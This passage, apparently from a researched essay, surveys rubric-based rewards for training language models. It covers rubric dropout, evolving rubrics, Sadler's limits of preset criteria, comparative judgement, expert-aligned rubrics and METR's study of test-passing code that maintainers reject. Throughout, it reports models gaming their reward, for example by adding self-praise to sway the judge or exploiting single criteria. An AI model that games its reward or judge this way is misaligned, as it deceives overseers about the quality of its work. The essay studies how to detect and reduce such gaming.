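These criteria may have worked well partly because of how He and colleagues calculated the reward. A response earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single sentence of self-praise reduced its reward to 0. In a long rubric that adds up points, the same sentence would lose very few points, and a model might gain more than that by misleading the judge. Criteria against known tricks therefore need a heavy weight or a rule that overrides the total. Training with the all-or-nothing reward also led to a higher benchmark score than training with a reward based on the share of criteria met (58.1% against 53.6%), but the benchmark also uses all-or-nothing scoring, which favours a model trained that way.

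A fixed list can penalise only the tricks its author knows about. *RubricArmor* looks for others by attacking the rubric before training, but a model can still discover new ones over thousands of training steps.

### Hiding criteria at random

If a criterion earns points at every training step, the model can rely on any shortcut that satisfies it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore hides a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and the method needs no extra calls to the judge.

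Randomly hiding criteria might help because training then gets a steadier signal from responses that are better in several ways than from those that exploit one criterion. Suppose one response leads the others by meeting a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads by meeting four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always 0 or 4, while the second is between 1 and 3 in 14 of 16 cases. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, and their experiments don't establish it. One drawback is that a response that leads only because it warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin gets the same unsteady signal as one that exploits a criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could exempt vital criteria from hiding, but they didn't test this.

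They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained models on benchmarks that weren't used in training. The table shows the results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The last two columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject | Criteria hidden | Best score | Late score | Criteria wrongly credited, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
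| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have worked better. The science model trained on full rubrics peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points higher than the model trained with half the criteria hidden scored late in training. But finding the peak requires regular grading by a stronger judge, and the one in this study cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

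The medical gains may also be no larger than chance variation. Yang and colleagues did only one training run per setting, except that they trained the medical model with 4 billion parameters twice with half the criteria hidden. One of those runs had a late score of 26.2%, three points above the 23.2% without hiding, but the other scored 23.1%. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

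The share of criteria hidden also matters. In medicine, hiding 60% of them led to a lower score late in training (27.7%) than hiding none, probably because too few criteria remained to represent the whole task. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most led to an even lower score, 27.0%.

Many rubrics also contain near-duplicates, so hiding one criterion can leave another that rewards the same trick. If two criteria test the same thing and each is independently hidden half the time, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and hiding them together raises this to 50%. Grouping improved late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. But the medical model was run twice with each method, and grouping was 2.8 points better in the later pair of runs and 1.1 points worse in the earlier pair.

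Hiding criteria can't make up for missing ones. The stronger judge in this study also graded with a rubric, so anything its criteria left out would not affect the scores.

### Updating criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues add missing criteria to the rubric as the model changes. At each step, they sample eight pairs of responses to a prompt. One response in each pair comes from the current model, and the other from either the original model or the version from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain, and the judge applies them together with the human-written ones.

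When a rubric is missing criteria, each training step can differ from the step a complete rubric would have produced. This difference has a proven upper limit, which is proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. If the missing criteria are worth 6 points in total, adding one worth 4 reduces the limit by two thirds. The actual difference may be much smaller than the limit. For example, a missing criterion that every response meets has no effect on training.

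The table compares this method with simpler ones. The first three columns of results are for models trained on everyday requests, and the GPQA-Diamond results are for models trained on science and mathematics questions. Arena-Hard is similar to AlpacaEval.

| Training rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
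| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Human-written, plus a fixed general list | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

The headline gain on AlpacaEval, from 46.4% to 55.0%, shrinks to 2.4 points after adjusting for length, and a fixed general list did almost as well on the adjusted score. Comparing with the original model instead of the previous step gave 31.5%, which is slightly better. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of its 198 questions. The updated rubrics did better on nearly every measure, so they probably help, but the headline gain overstates how much.

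Some of the new criteria address the faults that Mahmoud and colleagues later measured. One requires that a response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". An author might not think to write this absence criterion before seeing a model pad its answers.

But the instructions to o3-mini forbid criteria that aren't based on one of the two responses, so if both omit a warning, the rubric will too. Mistakes can also get into the rubric. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards answers that mention limewater turning milky. They describe the added sentence "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable feature that the rubric doesn't cover. A criterion based on that sentence would reward a false claim, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

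DR Tulu, a 2025 project by Rulin Shao and colleagues that trains models to write research reports, also changes its rubrics during training. Wang and colleagues cite its use of negative constraints as another way to reduce reward hacking.

Because scores from different versions of a rubric aren't comparable, developers also need a separate test that stays the same. Rezaei and colleagues used held-out prompts with human-written rubrics. Updating the training rubric raised the average score on this test from 61.0% to 63.2% for everyday requests and from 39.2% to 41.5% for science and mathematics. The human-written rubrics can have gaps too, so people should also judge some of the test responses without any rubric.

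## Which kinds of quality resist being written as criteria?

When people judge a response without a rubric, their verdict sometimes differs from the rubric's score, and adding criteria doesn't always remove the difference. Teachers had this problem long before AI developers did.

### Criteria that appear during marking

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argued that no fixed list of criteria fully captures the quality of complex work such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. When he discussed marking with university teachers, he found that some work a teacher thought brilliant couldn't get the top grade because it did not excel on every criterion. Other work did well on every criterion and was still mediocre.

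Sometimes a teacher can name a quality that the rubric lacks. Suppose students write letters as tenants complaining to their landlord about a leak, and the rubric checks that each letter describes the leak, cites the tenancy agreement and asks for a repair by a certain date. One letter doesn't cite the agreement but points out that the water will soon reach the landlord's own shop downstairs. This may be the most persuasive sentence in any letter, but it earns no marks. Sadler calls a quality like this an "emergent" criterion. A teacher who has published the rubric can't reward it without breaking an implicit promise to the students that nothing else will count.

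The author could add a criterion about the landlord's own interests to the next version. But published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, and Sadler once collected more than 50 from existing lists without exhausting the possibilities. Any usable rubric is therefore a sample of the possible criteria, and some work will be good in a way that it misses.

A longer list still wouldn't show how the qualities work together. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and any of these combinations could make a piece better or worse than its separate scores suggest. A joke may help a firm letter but ruin a rambling one. An expert may also fail a letter that never asks for a repair, however good the rest is, or forgive several faults because of one excellent argument.

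Sadler proposes a strict test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or create outstanding work that fails to excel on some criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not good. *RubricArmor*'s attacks automate the search for the second kind of work. The search for the first kind, which a rubric would wrongly fail, gets much less attention.

Sadler didn't count how often these mismatches occur, though the totals that RiceChem's graders adjusted suggest they can be fairly common. His argument also assumes that a piece of work has a true grade and that a well-run overall judgement can come closer to it than a list of criteria can. He acknowledges that nobody can check this independently. When the two disagree, the list may be incomplete, or the work may have charmed the teacher into misjudging it.

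Sadler limits his objection to tasks with many good answers that differ in kind. If a task requires a method that works, runs efficiently and handles difficult cases, those criteria may fully define quality for that task.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Some qualities are hard to describe even after an expert has noticed them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such understanding tacit knowledge, and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by steering into a fall. Physicists can state the rule for this, but most cyclists don't know it, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride. Sadler applies the idea to marking, where some criteria may be impossible to state and people come to share them only by looking at work together.

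"AI slop" may be hard to capture fully in criteria. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), expert writers marked passages in 150 news articles and 100 answers to questions. They disagreed about whether a text was slop, but a list of specific faults helped explain their judgments. So a description can capture part of a quality that people mostly recognise by feel.

Quality that experts recognize through tacit knowledge is hard to write as criteria, but it can be measured. Experts who can't explain a preference can still choose the better of two texts, and a model can learn from their choices, as in Sun and colleagues' method.

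### Too specific, too general or too long

James Popham (1997), in ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics*, accepted that explicit criteria could work but thought most rubrics were too badly made to help anyone teach. Some had criteria tied to a single task, such as interpreting a picture of a vacuum bottle, which don't help a student with the next task. Others were so general that they didn't explain what makes an answer good. Many were also too long for a busy teacher to use. He recommended three to five criteria, each describing a part of the skill that students could learn.

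Some of these objections apply to AI more than others. A model judge will read a long rubric, so length matters less. Task-specific criteria are also less of a problem in training, because a model sees thousands of tasks with different rubrics, whereas a student may see only one. The objection to general criteria applies more, as Gunjal and colleagues found.

Popham also warned against confusing a test with the skill it represents. Teachers who drill one problem may raise students' scores on it without improving their mathematics. Similarly, a model trained on an incomplete rubric can score higher without getting better at the task.

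He conceded that scorers are more likely to agree when criteria are detailed and task-specific, but told teachers to put usefulness for instruction ahead of agreement if they had to choose. Someone comparing two models would often choose agreement.

### The case for explicit criteria

The usual argument for explicit criteria is that they make grading fairer. *Mark My Words* quotes the British quality agency for universities, whose code of practice asks for clear information about assessment in order to reduce inconsistent marking and perceived unfairness. Sadler lists further reasons: students know what to aim for and can see where their grade came from, and markers apply the same standard to everyone.

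Openness is useful in AI evaluation too. If a model loses points for omitting the daily limit for ibuprofen, its developer can check the response, dispute the verdict or argue that the criterion is wrong. The developer has little to dispute if an expert says only that another response "felt better".

Overall judgement also has well-known faults. According to Sadler, a run of excellent essays can lower the mark of an average one that follows, knowing a student's personality can affect the grade, and markers may become stricter or more lenient as they work through a pile. He adds that splitting the judgement into criteria probably doesn't remove these faults, since markers still have to judge each criterion.

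Research reviews offer stronger evidence that explicit criteria make scoring reliable than that they make it valid. In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when the criteria are specific to the topic and markers also get examples or training. They did not find that using a rubric is enough to make a judgement valid.

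Even the gain in reliability depends on markers using the criteria as written. Bloxham notes in *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education* that unreliable marking is well documented, that written standards still need individual interpretation, and that research has found markers don't always use those standards.

### Choosing the better of two

In comparative judgement, a judge reads two pieces and chooses the better one, then does the same with other pairs, without using a list of criteria or giving numerical marks. A statistical model turns the choices into a scale. The British company No More Marking uses the method to assess schoolchildren's writing.

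The most common statistical model is Bradley-Terry, which gives each piece a strength. If letter A has strength *a* and letter B has strength *b*, then

chance that a judge prefers A to B = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Suppose judges prefer letter A to B in 8 of 12 comparisons, and B to C in 9 of 12. On these results alone, A is twice as strong as B (8 to 4) and B is three times as strong as C (9 to 3). Although nobody has compared A with C, A should therefore be six times as strong as C and win 6/7 of their comparisons, or about 86%.

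Suppose judges do compare A with C, and A wins only 9 of 12 comparisons, or 75%. No set of strengths reproduces all three results exactly, so we fit the model by choosing the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. If C's strength is set to 1, B's is 2.38 and A's is 3.90.

| Pair | First letter's wins | Observed share | Share predicted by the fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8 of 12 | 67% | 62% |
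| B against C | 9 of 12 | 75% | 70% |
| A against C | 9 of 12 | 75% | 80% |

The predictions miss each result by about 5 points, but they give each letter the right total number of wins (17 for A, 13 for B and 6 for C). Judges don't need to compare every pair when there are more letters. A hundred letters form 4,950 pairs, but the model can place all the letters on one scale from a fraction of those pairs, as long as chains of comparisons connect the letters.

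The judges can reward the sentence about the landlord's shop even if nobody foresaw it, because nobody has told them what to look for. But the scale shows only which letters are better than others, and all of them may be bad, so an author who needs a pass mark has to include some letters of known quality. A single scale also can't represent preferences that go in a circle, as when judges prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its tone, and C to A for its evidence. The result also doesn't include the judges' reasons, so a developer learns that a model's letters are weak but not what to fix.

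The method also depends on the judges. If they all favour longer letters, their choices will be consistent and the scale will look excellent despite the bias. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists length among the known biases of model judges, along with a response's position in the pair and a preference for the judge's own writing. An evaluator can correct for position by showing each pair in both orders, but the other two biases are harder to remove.

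### When model judges prefer the model's version

In September 2026, researchers at Meta tested whether model judges recognise expert academic writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that they took published computer science papers, removed a section such as the introduction or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement. A judge then compared the original and the replacement in both orders. Replacements had to be within about 15% of the original length, because early ones had been two or three times as long.

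Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judge used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for each task, the AI version scored higher every time.

A standard rubric made the preference stronger. The researchers found that their first rubrics tended to reward breadth and smooth prose and to penalise experts for leaving things out on purpose. It is easy to write a criterion for a topic that an introduction should mention, but much harder to write one for a topic that a good author would save for later, because that depends on the rest of the paper.

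The test assumes that the published sections are better. This is reasonable on average, but some published introductions are bad, and a model may occasionally have improved on one.

Meta's remedy is called Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics, or RL-XAR:

1. Collect passages by experts and have a model write alternatives.
2. Revise the instructions for generating rubrics until the experts' passages score higher.
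3. Train a model on the resulting rubrics.
4. Repeat the process with the improved model, looking for new weaknesses.

In a preliminary check, the researchers revised the instructions over seven rounds, using 52 sections from 13 papers. On the five papers held out for validation, the experts went from trailing the model by an average of 4.2 points to leading it by 2.76, and they first led in the fourth round. The new instructions therefore worked on held-out papers, although five papers is very few.

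They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. The scores below come from Meta's own rubrics, on a scale where human writing gets 10.

| Type of writing | Before training | After training | Best other model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

On paper sections, the trained model scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three rubrics. These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers had revised the rubrics until human passages won. Human passages can win because a rubric describes good writing, or because it describes habits that distinguish people from models. A model trained on a rubric of such habits would learn to sound human without necessarily writing better. The researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may still favour their own model.

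There were only 38 human judgements of the models' writing. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. The other 20 judgements were of stories, and the trained model won 19. These results are too lopsided to be chance, so the training evidently improved on a weak starting point. But none of the judgements compared the trained model with an expert, so they don't support the claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, that "we've solved the AI slop problem".

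### Code that passes its tests but nobody would merge

Explicit tests may not be enough to judge quality even in software, where graders can run a program to check whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, grades a model's fix by running tests. But in those projects, a maintainer reads each proposed change before merging it into the main code.

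For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. Nearly all the AI-written changes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose changes maintainers would merge 34% of the time therefore scores 50%.

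After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24 points below test scores on average, compared with 35 points without it, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Test scores also seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but METR considers that finding shaky. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available when released.

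Only some of the maintainers' reasons show that quality is hard to write as criteria. Some changes didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which another test could have caught. Other changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A rubric can include a written convention, but it is harder to specify how much code is too much for a given fix, or what makes a solution suit the way the rest of the program is built.

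The human changes show how noisy expert judgement can be. Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that had been merged, although their average rating for the human changes was about 90% of the way to acceptable. Some of the rejections may have happened because the issues were old and the reviewers couldn't use the projects' usual automatic checks. But one maintainer's verdict is still too noisy to treat as the true grade.

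The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newer figures are more reliable than those from METR's earlier comparison, which covered one model and 18 tasks and used METR's own staff as reviewers. But they are already dated, because the most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

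Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from a real change may be too strict, because they were written to check that change rather than every valid solution. This seems to be rarer on SWE-bench Verified, where people had screened the tests. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

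### When checklists help a model judge

If some qualities don't fit a checklist, a judge might do better to use one only when necessary. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, with eight model judges and six ways of generating checklists. Each judge assessed every case ten times without a checklist, then used one only for the cases where its verdicts varied by more than a set amount.

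Judges chose the better response in each of 885 pairs and rated 250 single responses from 1 to 5. Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference for pairs in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, but for single ratings in none of them.

Checklists in general also helped more clearly with pairs, where six of the eight judges were least accurate without one. No method of writing the checklists was consistently best. GPT-4o did best on both tasks with checklists of what a correct answer was expected to contain, while other judges did best with simpler or revised lists.

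Furuhashi and colleagues then removed checklist items one at a time to find those that pulled a judge's rating away from people's. In checklists that had lowered agreement overall, about 40% of the items did so individually, though usually only slightly. The researchers read a sample of these items and considered more than 85% of them usable. About three quarters of the usable items matched something in a checklist written by people.

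This resembles Sadler's mismatch, because sensible criteria worsened the match with overall ratings. But the ratings were unreliable. Scores from the three experts who rated the single responses correlated with one another at only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones. A good criterion can lower agreement with ratings like these. The item analysis also used the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which may have misapplied some of the items.

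The researchers classified 43 of the 50 single-response tasks and 75 of 85 sampled pairs as open, meaning they had many possible good answers. They suspected that checklists work less well on open questions, which would follow from Sadler's argument, but they didn't compare results for open and closed ones.

### Choosing a remedy

Example responses are probably the best place to start when experts can recognise a quality but not describe it. They are easy to produce, and they show where a boundary lies without defining it. They won't settle every disagreement, since marked examples made a model judge only slightly more accurate on RiceChem. An author should include good responses that differ from one another, since a judge with only one example may reward responses for resembling it.

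An overall judgement alongside the criteria can catch what they miss. It should stay out of the total, because it partly covers the same qualities and Sadler warns that adding it counts them twice. Instead, if an expert thinks highly of a letter that scores badly, the rubric's author can ask why. A reason the expert can state may become a new criterion, and a letter whose appeal nobody can explain can become an example. The expert should judge before seeing the rubric's score, so that the score doesn't influence the judgement. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses a similar design for AI-written research. Scientists judge anonymous follow-ups to their own papers, and the researchers compare those judgements with rubrics written before the scientists saw any follow-ups.

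A model's overall verdict is a weaker warning that the criteria have missed something. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, an AI agent built a benchmark for testing other agents, and a model judge checked it on correctness, feasibility, usefulness, whether it measured what it was supposed to, and overall quality. The chosen version passed all five checks, but Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it, so the benchmark was too easy to separate strong models. On a different benchmark, Opus 5 scored 65.9 when a person had supplied a detailed specification and source material, and 83.1 when the benchmark was built from only a one-sentence description. The person's knowledge evidently helped most when it came as specific instructions, so at least some of it could be written down. But Li and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to delegate the decision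 about which problems are worth posing.

Pairwise comparison suits qualities such as persuasiveness and style, where graders can rank responses but have no natural pass mark. It works badly for requirements that every response must meet. If two answers both recommend ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, one will win even though both are dangerous. A rubric author can use criteria to rule out dangerous answers and then have judges compare the rest. For writing, Meta's results are a reason to have people make at least some of those comparisons.

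Training makes the problem harder, because a model can learn to exploit a learned preference as easily as a written criterion. Ye and Benton (2026) address this for tasks where experts can judge quality well but have time to read only a few outputs. They train a model against a stand-in for the experts' judgement, stop when the model begins to over-optimise it, and ask the experts to comment on what the model now writes. They then update the stand-in and resume training. This lets the experts object in ordinary language to a habit that didn't exist when training began, without first turning the objection into a criterion.
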